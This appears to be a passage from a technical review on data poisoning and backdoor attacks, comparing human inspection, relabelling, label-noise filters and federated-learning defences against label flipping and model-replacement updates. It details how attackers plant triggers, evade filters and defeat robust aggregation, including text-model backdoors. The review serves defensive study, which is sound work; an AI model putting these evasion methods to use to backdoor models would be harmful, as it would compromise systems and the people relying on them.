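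The best evidence on what people notice comes from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned a tenth of each set with a different attack. They then recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. Three of them inspected each set, judging whether each image was clean and its label fitted.

| Type of poison | Share the inspectors caught |
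|---|---|
| Labels changed, images untouched | 92% |
| Labels and images changed | 89% |
| Images changed, labels correct | Less than 14% |

The inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images, so they did barely better than chance at spotting clean-label poison. The claim that people recognise dirty-label poison is therefore broadly right, as long as they look at it.

False alarms become a serious problem when poison is rare. If the same inspectors went through 50,000 images with 25 dirty-label poisons, they would catch about 22 of them and flag about 4,600 clean images, so only about one flagged image in 200 would be poisoned. Deleting every flagged image would leave about three poisoned ones, probably too few for BadNets, but the buyer would also lose 9% of the good data. The inspectors might also catch fewer poisons than this, because people may be less alert when one image in 2,000 is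 bad than when they find a bad one every few minutes.

Other studies tested whether people could spot the trigger itself. Nguyen and Tran trained 40 people to recognise backdoor images and showed them traffic signs. The participants caught 91% to 99% of the images with older triggers such as patches and blended pictures. When the trigger was a slight warping of the whole image, they caught 61% of the backdoor images and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones.

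Clean-label triggers can be even harder to spot. Xiang and colleagues told 20 participants what triggers look like and asked them to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five. The participants did no better than chance. In *Megatron* (2024), volunteers saw a clean picture next to its poisoned version, and for about half of the pairs, they picked the poisoned one less than 48% of the time. Someone inspecting a real dataset wouldn't have the clean version for comparison.

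Poisoned text tends to be easier to spot when the trigger sounds unnatural. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) asked 34 students to pick the one text in five that contained a trigger. When the trigger was a topic, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, but they found one awkward trigger sentence 97% of the time. After the attackers reworded that sentence to fit its surroundings, the students found it 44% of the time. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), two of six PhD students found the single poisoned sentence among 100 without seeing any labels, but the test was too small to support a conclusion.

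### Relabelling the whole dataset

A buyer who can't find the poisoned samples could discard all the labels and pay for new ones. Relabeling can defeat even an attack too small for a random check to find, but the new labels have errors too.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images three new labels. Individual labels differed from the original about 18% of the time, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9%. A buyer who relabelled CIFAR-10 this way to remove 25 malicious errors would introduce about 4,500 accidental ones.

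The backdoor would still very probably fail. If the new labels are wrong for 9% of the poisoned pictures, only two or three of the 25 would have a wrong label, which may not be the one the attacker chose. Of 1,000 labels that FLIP had changed, about 90 would still be wrong, and FLIP rarely worked even with 150. Relabelling is a weaker defence if the attacker picked two classes that people confuse, such as dogs and cats, because some honest mistakes would then restore the attacker's labels.

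Clean-label poison survives relabelling because its labels already look right. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) used an image generator to make starting images for such attacks, including Sleeper Agent. Annotators who didn't know which images were synthetic gave 96.8% of the synthetic ones the label the attacker intended. They agreed with the existing label on 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Buying 50,000 new labels would therefore leave nearly all of the poison in the dataset.

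In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), human annotators read poisoned film reviews from several older, supposedly clean-label attacks and found that the sentiment of some reviews didn't match their label. These mislabelled reviews had made the attacks look more effective. Relabelling would correct them if the annotators were careful. In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), however, seven Mechanical Turk workers, all with approval ratings of at least 99%, judged the sentiment of each of 1,194 texts, and their majority vote was only slightly better than chance, even on clean texts.

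A buyer who suspects poison should hide the old labels from the new annotators. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators who see a proposed label tend to accept it when they are unsure, although the effect varied by dataset and was weak or absent for street scenes in KITTI. ImageNet's original workers only had to confirm that a picture showed the proposed class, which may help explain why some tigers were labeled as cats.

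The buyer can keep the old labels and send experts only the pictures on which the old and new labels disagree. For CIFAR-10 that would be about 4,500 pictures, including nearly all the dirty-label poison. Northcutt and colleagues' experts spent 67 seconds on each picture, so checking these would take about 84 hours, compared with 930 hours for the whole dataset. The experts would also see the poisoned pictures closer together, so they would be more likely to notice that the same yellow square appears in many of them.

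## Do label-noise filters catch mislabelled poison?

Paying people to relabel 50,000 pictures is expensive, but software for finding ordinary label errors already exists. Most of it trains a model and flags the pictures whose labels differ from the model's predictions. This can catch a truck labelled "bird" by accident but miss one that an attacker mislabelled. Unlike accidental errors, which have little in common, poisoned pictures usually share a trigger, and once the model has learned the trigger, its predictions match the false labels.

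### High loss or low loss?

Suppose a buyer trains a model only on a small set of pictures with trusted labels. The model has never seen the trigger, a sticker, so it might give a truck with the sticker a 1% probability of being a bird. The label "bird" would then have a loss of 4.6, far higher than a typical correct label. Turner and colleagues used this effect to find about 20 of their 100 poisoned pictures among the 300 with the highest loss.

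That is enough to alert someone who looks through the 300. Deleting all 300 would probably not have stopped the attack, because about 80 poisoned pictures would have remained, and the standard attack needed only about 75. The ranking was probably this rough because a classifier trained on about a hundred pictures per class also misclassifies many ordinary pictures, which gives them a high loss too.

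A buyer without trusted pictures has to train on the poisoned set itself. If the model learns the sticker, it might give the same truck a 99% probability of being a bird. The loss is then 0.01, lower than for many correctly labelled pictures. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average training loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data.

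Shen and Sanghavi reported the opposite in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018). With 250 backdoor images in CIFAR-10, their model was more accurate on the clean images than on the poisoned ones early in training. They therefore proposed keeping only the images with the lowest loss, up to a fixed share of the dataset, retraining on those, and repeating. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the simple BadNets attacks in the earlier work. But their own models also learned BadNets quickly, so a likelier reason seems to be the amount of poison, which was 0.5% of the training set in Shen and Sanghavi's experiment and 10% in Li and colleagues'.

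If the model has already learned the trigger, discarding high-loss pictures makes the problem worse. With 250 poisoned pictures among 50,000, the poisoning rate is 0.5%. A buyer who keeps the half with the lowest loss discards many birds that are correctly labelled but hard to recognise, and may keep all 250 poisoned pictures, which would raise the rate to 1%. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses this effect to collect a set with a very high share of poison, which then helps to remove the backdoor. It retrains on low-loss examples in rounds because no single loss threshold precisely separates poisoned from clean examples.

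### Using fast learning against the attacker

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) looks for poison among the pictures with the lowest loss. Many clean pictures also reach a low loss after enough training, so Li and colleagues change the early part of training to keep the two groups apart. They replace the loss ℓ of each picture with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is 0.5. While a picture's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. When it falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean pictures therefore hover around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the recorded label, while the loss on many poisoned pictures drops too fast for this to hold it back.

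After 20 passes through the data, ABL sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. It then continues training normally on the rest, but raises the loss on the pictures it set aside, so that the model unlearns the connection between trigger and label. This can work even if ABL finds only some of the poison, because all the poisoned pictures share that connection.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. BadNets' success rate fell from 100% to 3%. Discarding suspicious pictures was less effective. When Li and colleagues removed a fifth of the training set and retrained from scratch, BadNets still succeeded 11% of the time. Some of these improvements may come from random cropping and flipping, which they used with the defences but not in the undefended attacks.

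ABL needs the model to learn the poison quickly, and an attacker can prevent this by using less of it. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, tested ABL alongside a check that works in the opposite direction. They first trained a model on ten trusted pictures per class, then continued training only on pictures whose labels matched the model's current guess. These are the shares of poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures that each method caught:

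| Attack | Poisoning rate | ABL (lowest loss) | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pattern, false labels | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| Corner pattern, false labels | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Blended picture, false labels, cover samples | 5% | 0% | 98% |
| Blended picture, false labels, cover samples | 0.3% | 0% | 95% |
| High-frequency pattern, correct labels | 5% | 93% | 0% |
| High-frequency pattern, correct labels | 0.3% | 1% | 0% |

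Cover samples are extra pictures that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Because the trigger then doesn't always appear with the target label, the model learns the backdoor more slowly. It recognises the ordinary content of the mislabelled pictures before it learns the backdoor, so the label check catches those pictures but ABL misses them.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models learn strong backdoors before the clean data and weak ones after it. The corner pattern at 0.3% doesn't fit this conclusion neatly. With only 150 poisoned pictures, it succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, yet both methods missed nearly all of those pictures. Presumably the model learned the pattern too slowly for the poisoned pictures to have the very lowest losses, but soon enough for its predictions to match their false labels.

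*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes several later methods that refine how ABL splits the data. ASD caught 12% of those 150 pictures, and PIPD caught none. Another method, ESTI, caught all of them on CIFAR-10 but none in the same test on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Guo and colleagues had more success when they combined the label check with a measure of how far each picture's features lie from those of the trusted pictures. This caught 86% to 100% of the poison in all six CIFAR-10 tests while flagging 2% to 3% of the clean pictures.

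An attacker can also make the model learn the poison more slowly by using several target classes. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) found a rapid early drop in loss only when all the poison had the same target. With ten target classes, the loss was higher on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones.

In text classification, *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses the model's fast learning of poisoned examples to identify the target class, which is easier than identifying the poisoned examples themselves. It finds the 5% of examples on which the model's confidence varies most during early training and takes their most common label as the target. This can work even if many of the flagged examples are clean, as long as there are enough poisoned ones to make the target label the most common.

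### Comparing the label with the model's prediction

Confident learning, the filter behind many of the error rates for well-known test sets, tries to avoid judging an example with a model that has already trained on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start by dividing the data into parts. For each part, a model trained on the others predicts the probability of every class. The filter then calculates a threshold for each class j:

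tⱼ = the average probability of class j, over all examples labelled j

If an example has another label but its probability for class j is at least the threshold tⱼ, the filter counts it as a mislabelled member of j. For instance, if pictures labelled "truck" get an average truck probability of 0.8, a picture labelled "bird" with a truck probability of 0.9 counts as a mislabelled truck. When several classes pass their thresholds, the filter chooses the most probable one. Separate thresholds help because a model may be generally more confident about some classes than others.

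The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A leopard image may be more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but those probabilities are the same for every leopard image. The method also assumes that the images themselves are free of errors. A dirty-label backdoor violates both assumptions because the attacker alters particular truck images and mislabels exactly those.

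Dividing the data doesn't necessarily help against a trigger. If 100 poisoned pictures are spread over five parts, each model trains on four parts containing about 80 of them. That may be enough for the model to learn the trigger and confidently predict the false labels of the other 20, leaving the filter no disagreement to flag. An accidental error is easier to catch because a model usually can't predict it from the other errors.

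Another common filter, Area Under the Margin, tracks how strongly a model prefers an example's recorded label during training. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), mislabelled examples score low because training on other examples pushes the model towards a different label. When poisoned examples share a trigger, training on the others pushes the model towards the recorded label instead.

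Label-noise filters can miss even ordinary labelling errors. Larson and Leach reviewed the labels of all 40,000 scanned pages in RVL-CDIP's test set and found that 11.8% were wrong or uncertain. They then ran confident learning on the same pages, which gave an estimated error rate of 2% to 6%, depending on the model. With default settings, the filter caught less than a quarter of the labels their review had identified. Flagging every page where the model's prediction and the label disagreed caught up to 38%, but about half or more of the flagged pages had correct labels.

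A nearest-neighbour check compares each picture with the pictures whose features are most similar, and flags it if too few of them share its label. A truck labelled "bird" should be flagged because its neighbours are mostly trucks. The check assumes that the features reflect what is in the picture. If they come from a model trained on the poisoned labels, the mislabelled truck's features may have become more like those of birds.

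### Looking for a shared pattern

Spectral methods don't ask whether a label fits. They take all the pictures with the same label and look for a subgroup that stands out. If h is the list of features for a picture and h̄ the average for its class, the score is

s = (h − h̄)ᵀ v

where v is the direction in which the features of that class vary most. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that a shared trigger can create this dominant direction, so the poisoned pictures get unusual scores. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which introduced the method, found that the poison separated in the model's features but not in the raw pixels. A network has good reason to amplify the trigger, since the trigger alone predicts the label. Activation clustering uses the same idea but splits each class into two clusters.

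These filters need the model to have learned the backdoor, which is the very thing that undermines a comparison between prediction and label. They also need the trigger to vary the features more than the ordinary differences between birds do. *RPP* (2026) compared several detectors on poisoned training data. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, followed by the share of clean samples wrongly flagged:

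| Filter | BadNets, false labels | Blend, false labels | Sleeper Agent, correct labels | Narcissus, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93% / 6% | 92% / 5% | 61% / 5% | 12% / 9% |
| Activation clustering | 98% / 3% | 96% / 6% | 46% / 18% | 9% / 27% |
| ABL | 86% / 4% | 90% / 10% | 20% / 2% | 2% / 3% |
| ASSET | 90% / 18% | 83% / 16% | 53% / 15% | 92% / 4% |

All four filters caught most of the mislabelled poison. Only ASSET, which compares the training data with a small trusted set, caught most of the Narcissus samples. Results for the same attack can differ a lot between experiments. Li and colleagues found that spectral signatures and activation clustering did poorly against Blend, perhaps because they counted only the most suspicious 1% of the pictures.

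As with human inspectors, false alarms are a problem when poison is rare. If a filter wrongly flagged 6% of a set of 50,000, the buyer would lose about 3,000 good pictures. With very little poison, the trigger may also fail to create the dominant direction within its class.

### Training with the wrong labels still in place

Some methods leave every picture in the training set and limit the effect of labels that look wrong. Generalised cross-entropy, for example, replaces the usual loss of −log p with

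(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability of the recorded label and q is a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier worked example, the mislabelled truck pushed the trigger's weight with a force of 0.99 and the ordinary bird with 0.05. With q = 0.7, the forces become 0.04 and 0.05, so the false label's advantage disappears. But this works only while p is low. If the model learns the trigger early, p rises and the loss treats the poisoned picture like any other.

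*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) presents DBD, a method meant to prevent that early learning. DBD first learns features from the pictures without labels. It then trains only the last layers with a noise-robust loss, keeps the labels of the pictures that fit best, and treats the others as unlabelled. It worked about equally well with three different noise-robust losses, so learning the features separately probably matters more than the choice of loss.

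In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, DBD put at least 97% of the mislabelled poison in the unlabelled group. It also put about half of the clean pictures there, although the model could still learn from them without their labels. Training took 9.2 hours, compared with 3.8 without a defence.

DBD assumes that false labels connect the trigger to the target class. If the trigger appears only on real birds, the model can learn to associate it with birds even without labels. Guo and colleagues found that DBD failed against their correctly labelled high-frequency pattern. It put 30% of the poison in the unlabelled group at one poisoning rate and 64% at the other. The original DBD paper reports that the method defended well against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. Its explanation is that poisoned pictures tend to cluster together in features learned from labels, but features learned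 without labels can separate them. Both results can be right, since the triggers were different.

### Checking labels with features that never saw them

Dey and Islam asked whether label filters fail because of their tests or because of the features they test. They used FLIP, which changes only labels, to put 1,500 false labels in CIFAR-10, with the faint wave as the trigger. They then ran the same tests on features from different networks.

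One network had trained on the poisoned labels. Another, DINOv2, is a public image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. Dey and Islam used it unchanged. As a control, they trained the victim's network on the correct labels, which a real buyer wouldn't have.

AUROC is the chance that a filter rates a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the nearest-neighbour check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2. With features from a network of the same design trained on correct labels, it scored 0.995. The network's design was therefore fine for finding wrong labels, but fitting the poison had spoiled its features.

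Their most successful filter compared each picture with the average features of every class:

max over c of ⟨f, μ_c⟩ − ⟨f, μ_y⟩

Here f stands for the picture's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and y is the recorded label. The brackets denote similarity. The score is zero if the picture's own label is the best match and positive if another class matches better. Because the averages use the dataset's own labels, trucks labelled "deer" distort the average for deer. Dey and Islam therefore recalculated the averages without the fifth of each class farthest from its original average.

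They also tested the victim's own loss and three spectral or clustering methods. One of these was SPECTRE, a more robust version of spectral signatures that FLIP's creators recommend. The table gives the number of clean pictures that each filter would delete in order to catch 90% of the false labels:

| Filter | Trucks to be classified as deer | Dogs to be classified as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |
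| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | 90% never reached |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | 90% never reached |
| Class averages on DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE did not reach the 90% mark for dogs even after deleting half of every class. The loss filter, which treats high loss as suspicious, did better than guessing for both pairs. FLIP's pictures don't contain the trigger, so the false labels have no single obvious pattern that the model can learn quickly. Searching among the lowest losses, as ABL does, would therefore probably turn up the wrong pictures.

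These comparisons are fair to the filters but slightly overstate how well a buyer would do, because a buyer doesn't know which labels are false and can't stop at exactly 90%. A threshold that a buyer could set in advance caught 91.3% of the false labels in the truck attack and 67.7% in the dog attack.

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious pictures and retrained the victim:

| Attack | Filter | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
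|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages on DINOv2 features | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages on DINOv2 features | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

For trucks, the backdoor was gone and clean accuracy was almost as high as with correct labels (92.6%). For dogs, the network still mistook 24.3% of images with the trigger for cats. Not all of these errors come from the poison, since a network trained on correct labels also mistakes 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats.

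Some dogs look enough like cats that their false labels don't stand out. To measure this, Dey and Islam counted the source-class pictures for which at least half of the nearest neighbours already had the target label. There were 265 such dogs and no such trucks. The count was 72 for cars labelled as trucks and 82 for cats labelled as dogs, and in both cases the attack succeeded about 25% of the time after filtering. A buyer may therefore be able to treat a count above zero as a warning that the filter will leave some poison behind, but a higher count didn't mean that more survived. Only one of the four pairs had a count of zero, so there is little evidence that a zero count means the filter will leave none.

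Extracting the DINOv2 features added about 8% to the time needed to train the victim model once. SPECTRE roughly doubled that time, because the buyer has to train a poisoned model before looking for poison in its features.

Using features from a model that was not trained on the poison does not improve every filter. In the dog attack, activation clustering scored 0.903 within the target class on the poisoned network's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method looks for a subgroup that training on the poison creates, and DINOv2 has had no such training. A buyer should therefore check whether labels fit with features from a model that was not trained on those labels, but look for a trigger's influence in a model that has learned the trigger.

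The evidence comes from one dataset, one kind of attack and a fixed 3% of false labels. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10, where giving each picture the label of pictures with similar DINOv2 features is 96.3% accurate. Medical scans or satellite images may be too unlike its training images for this to work. An attacker who knows which check a buyer will run can also favour false labels that pass it, which weakens the defence.

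A truck with a small sticker should still look like a truck to DINOv2, so the same check would probably catch most BadNets pictures, though Dey and Islam didn't test this.

### Why a better score can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam also ran confident learning on the DINOv2 features. In the dog attack, it had a slightly higher AUROC than the class averages (0.959 compared with 0.951). But when each filter deleted 2,728 pictures, 67.3% of the attack remained after confident learning and 25.7% after the class averages.

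This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the buyer deletes only the top of it. For example, two filters could rank a dataset that contains 1,500 poisoned pictures. The first puts 1,000 of them at the top and the other 500 behind 6,000 clean pictures. The second puts all 1,500 behind 2,000 clean pictures. In both rankings, a poisoned picture has an average of 2,000 clean ones ahead of it, so the AUROC is the same. If the buyer deletes the top 2,728 pictures, the first filter removes 1,000 poisoned pictures and the second removes only 728.

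The class averages did score higher on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, by 0.727 to 0.353. But a higher score on this measure didn't always mean that less of the attack survived retraining. In the truck attack, a finer version of the nearest-neighbour check scored slightly higher than the simple one (0.630 compared with 0.614) but let more of the attack survive (11.4% compared with 8.6%). That small difference may be due to chance. The gap between confident learning and the class averages is much harder to attribute to chance, and a buyer would have noticed it only by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a real buyer doesn't know.

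### When the labels are correct

A filter that only checks whether labels fit their examples can't detect most clean-label attacks, because the poison is correctly labelled. Guo and colleagues' label check caught none of the correctly labelled poison in CIFAR-10. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, such attacks defeat both simple label checks and basic spectral filters.

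There is an exception when the attacker alters a picture until its features belong to another class. In feature collision, a picture of a dog has nearly the same features as a picture of a fish, so a nearest-neighbour check may find that the pictures closest to it are labelled "fish". *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports that such a check, with a well-chosen number of neighbours, found virtually all the poison from two clean-label attacks while removing few clean images.

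Turner and colleagues perturb their bird pictures to raise the loss on a surrogate model, so the pictures may also have a high loss on a trusted model. An automatic filter might then delete them, but a person reviewing the flagged pictures would see birds labelled "bird" and probably put them back. Narcissus makes its pictures easier to classify, so they should have a low loss from the start.

Filters that look for examples the model learns quickly can catch correctly labelled poison if there is a lot of it. Li and colleagues used ABL to cut the success rate of two clean-label attacks to less than 0.1%. If these attacks poisoned 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, as in the same paper's experiments on training loss, they altered every picture in the target class. In Guo and colleagues' test, ABL caught 93% of the correctly labelled poison when the poison made up half of the target class,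 but 1% when it made up 3% of the class.

Guo and colleagues' measure of distance from trusted pictures worked better, catching 91% and 97% of the same poison on its own. Trusted data therefore remains valuable. *SCR* (2026), a newer detector, still relies on the buyer having a small set of correctly labelled reference pictures.

### Mixing false and correct labels

An attacker can put the trigger on both mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) designed such an attack in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* to make a backdoor more selective. To make the model misclassify only trucks with the trigger as birds, the attacker adds the trigger to some pictures of trucks and relabels them as birds. The attacker also adds it to pictures of cats, ships and other classes without changing their labels, so the model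 learns that the trigger matters only on trucks.

The three researchers tested detectors that examine a finished model without its training data. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that makes the model classify pictures from other classes as a suspected target class. Against an ordinary BadNets attack from one class to another on CIFAR-10, it detected the backdoor and identified the right target in 94% of trials. When the attacker added an equal number of correctly labelled pictures with the trigger, the rate fell to 48%. With a single-pixel trigger, it fell from 78% to 10%.

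The mislabelled pictures in the BadNets test made up only 0.1% of the training set, about 50 images, so hiding the backdoor took about 50 more. The effect probably occurs because an ordinary attack on trucks also affects other classes by accident, which makes the trigger easier to find. The researchers' improved version of another detector, MMBD, was more resistant but still fell from 96% to 70%. They tested ten models per attack and ran each detector five times on each model. Neural Cleanse also raised false alarms in 28% of trials on clean models.

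This experiment doesn't show how well the mixed attack evades filters on the training data. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues' cover samples, which also contain the trigger and have correct labels. With these samples in the training data, ABL found none of the poison, while the label check found at least 95% of it.

The correctly labelled pictures can hide the trigger's influence on the model, but the trucks labelled "bird" are still mislabelled, so a check that uses features learned without the labels should find many of them. If the buyer deletes all the mislabelled trucks, the only pictures left with the trigger will be correctly labelled ones from other classes, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger.

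## How does label flipping compare with model-update poisoning in federated learning?

All the filters discussed so far need access to the training examples, which the developer never receives in federated learning. Phones, hospitals or other "clients" keep their own data, train on it locally and send only the resulting changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Google's Gboard keyboard learns to suggest words this way. Because the server sees neither the inputs nor the labels, each client controls its own labels completely and doesn't need to make them look right.

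A malicious client can flip some labels and then train on them as the system prescribes. It can also ignore its data and send the server any numbers it likes, which is model-update poisoning. Flipping labels takes less access because, as *FLAegis* (2025) points out, it requires control over the labels but not the training process. For example, people could mislabel the photographs on their own phones without tampering with any software.

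In one variant of federated learning, most clients have no labels to flip. Goldblum and colleagues describe systems where each participant holds different facts about the same cases. For example, a shop might know what people bought and a bank might know which of them repaid a loan, so only the bank would have the labels.

### One client in a hundred

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends out the current global model G, a long list of parameters. Each client i trains it on local data, arrives at a changed model Lᵢ and returns the difference, Lᵢ − G. The server then computes

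G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

where n is the number of clients and η is a learning rate set by the server. If η is 1 and 100 clients all take part, this is a plain average, and each client's update counts for a hundredth.

In the earlier worked example, training on a truck with a sticker and the label "bird" raised the trigger's weight from 0 to 9.2. Suppose one client labels such photographs "bird", while the other 99 have no photographs of the sticker and don't change the trigger's weight. The first client could also multiply its update by 100 before sending it.

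| What the client does | Weight change it sends | Change in the global model | Probability of "bird" for a new truck with the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips labels and trains normally | 9.2 | 0.092 | 1.1% |
| Multiplies the update by 100 | 920 | 9.2 | 99% |
| Multiplies it, but the server caps the change at 18.4 | 18.4 | 0.184 | 1.2% |

Without the sticker, the probability is 1%, so the flipped labels have almost no effect in a single round. If the client took part in every round and nothing else changed the weight, the probability would reach 50% after 69 rounds. In real training, the other clients' updates keep changing the parameters that store the backdoor, so the backdoor may fade as fast as the client builds it.

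Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call the hundredfold version model replacement. An attacker who wants the global model to become X sends

L̃ = G + (n/η)(X − G)

The server's factor η/n cancels the attacker's n/η, so the new global model is X plus the honest clients' contributions. Late in training, the honest updates largely cancel each other, so the new model is very close to X. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the multiplier a little each round and check whether the backdoor has appeared.

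### Planting a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which the server picked at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they had green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall behind them. These triggers already appeared in some photographs, so the poison was ordinary photographs with a little added noise and false labels. Label flipping and model replacement could therefore start from the same data.

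A single malicious client that sent one scaled update immediately brought a backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually. Poisoning the data without scaling the update failed to plant the backdoor in one round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients and scaling their updates worked as well as controlling 20% and only poisoning data.

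That twentyfold difference comes from a narrow test. For each trigger, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on rotated and cropped copies of three photographs, and only the attacker had training images with the trigger.

The difference was larger for a model that predicts the next word, trained on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users. Attackers who scaled their updates needed 0.01% of the clients, or eight users, to make the model complete a chosen sentence with their word half the time. Data poisoning needed 400 users according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of the clients, or about 2,000 users, according to its results. Update poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients.

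With a pixel pattern like the one in BadNets, data poisoning's success rate stayed at 10%, no better than a clean model's on a test that includes real birds. Model replacement succeeded, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to stop the model from classifying nearly everything as a bird.

A client that can't add a trigger to its images could try a search like FLIP's, but a hundredth of the training images is probably too few for that.

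### Limiting the size of updates

A server can weaken model replacement by shrinking any update that is too long. With a limit S, it multiplies each update by

min(1, S / ‖Lᵢ − G‖)

Updates shorter than S stay as they are. In the table above, a limit of twice the ordinary size reduces the attacker's advantage from a hundredfold to twofold. The remaining advantage comes mostly from the freedom to choose the update's direction, since flipped labels can push the model only in directions that training on the client's data produces.

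Attackers can adapt to a limit on update size by scaling their updates to exactly that limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on the word predictor with 1,000 clients per round, the size limit in place, and random noise added to the average. The attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients. Tighter limits and more noise stopped it, but they also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary words.

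The server also has to be able to enforce the limit. A single update can leak a client's private data, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. In the version Bagdasaryan and colleagues discuss, the server can't detect that one update is a hundred times too large or identify who sent it.

A client that flips labels can also make its update larger by training on more mislabelled examples. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) strengthened label flipping this way in *Back to the Drawing Board*. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a malicious client trained on up to 50,000 mislabelled images, while an honest one had about 50. They recommend capping the amount of data each client may use, which they found highly effective against this attack.

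### Flipping labels to lower accuracy

Most research on label flipping in federated learning concerns attacks on accuracy, not backdoors.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided CIFAR-10 at random among 50 clients, five of which took part in each round. The malicious clients labelled all their dogs as cats and otherwise followed the rules. The table shows how much the share of dogs that the model recognised fell, averaged over ten runs:

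| Malicious clients out of 50 | Fall in the share of dogs recognised (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 25.4 |
| 15 | 49.5 |
| 20 | 69.2 |

With 20 malicious clients, the model no longer recognised any dogs. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because the other nine classes were largely unaffected and the model recognised more cats. A server that tracks only overall accuracy could easily miss the failure on dogs.

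The damage also disappeared quickly once the poisoning stopped. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds, the final model was about as good as one trained without poison. When they joined after round 75, the result depended heavily on whether any of them happened to take part in the last round. The final model recognised 57.5% of dogs if at least one did, and 73.1% if none did. A server with some trusted clients could presumably undo much of the damage by using only those clients at the end of training.

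### Flipped labels against crafted updates

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of attack against the same defences in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients and wanted to cause as many errors as possible. To flip labels, those clients reversed the order of the classes, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8.

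The server combined the clients' updates with one of three "robust" rules, because a single client that sends huge numbers can ruin a plain average. Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. The trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages what is left. The median takes the middle value of each parameter.

To defeat the last two rules, the attacker estimates which way training is about to move each parameter and sends a value just outside the honest range on the opposite side. The value is close enough to the honest ones to avoid looking like an outlier, but it still drags the result the wrong way, and the error builds up over many rounds. These are the resulting error rates for neural networks, with an attacker who knew only the data on the compromised clients:

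| Data | Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| Images of tumour tissue | Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% |
| Images of tumour tissue | Trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% |
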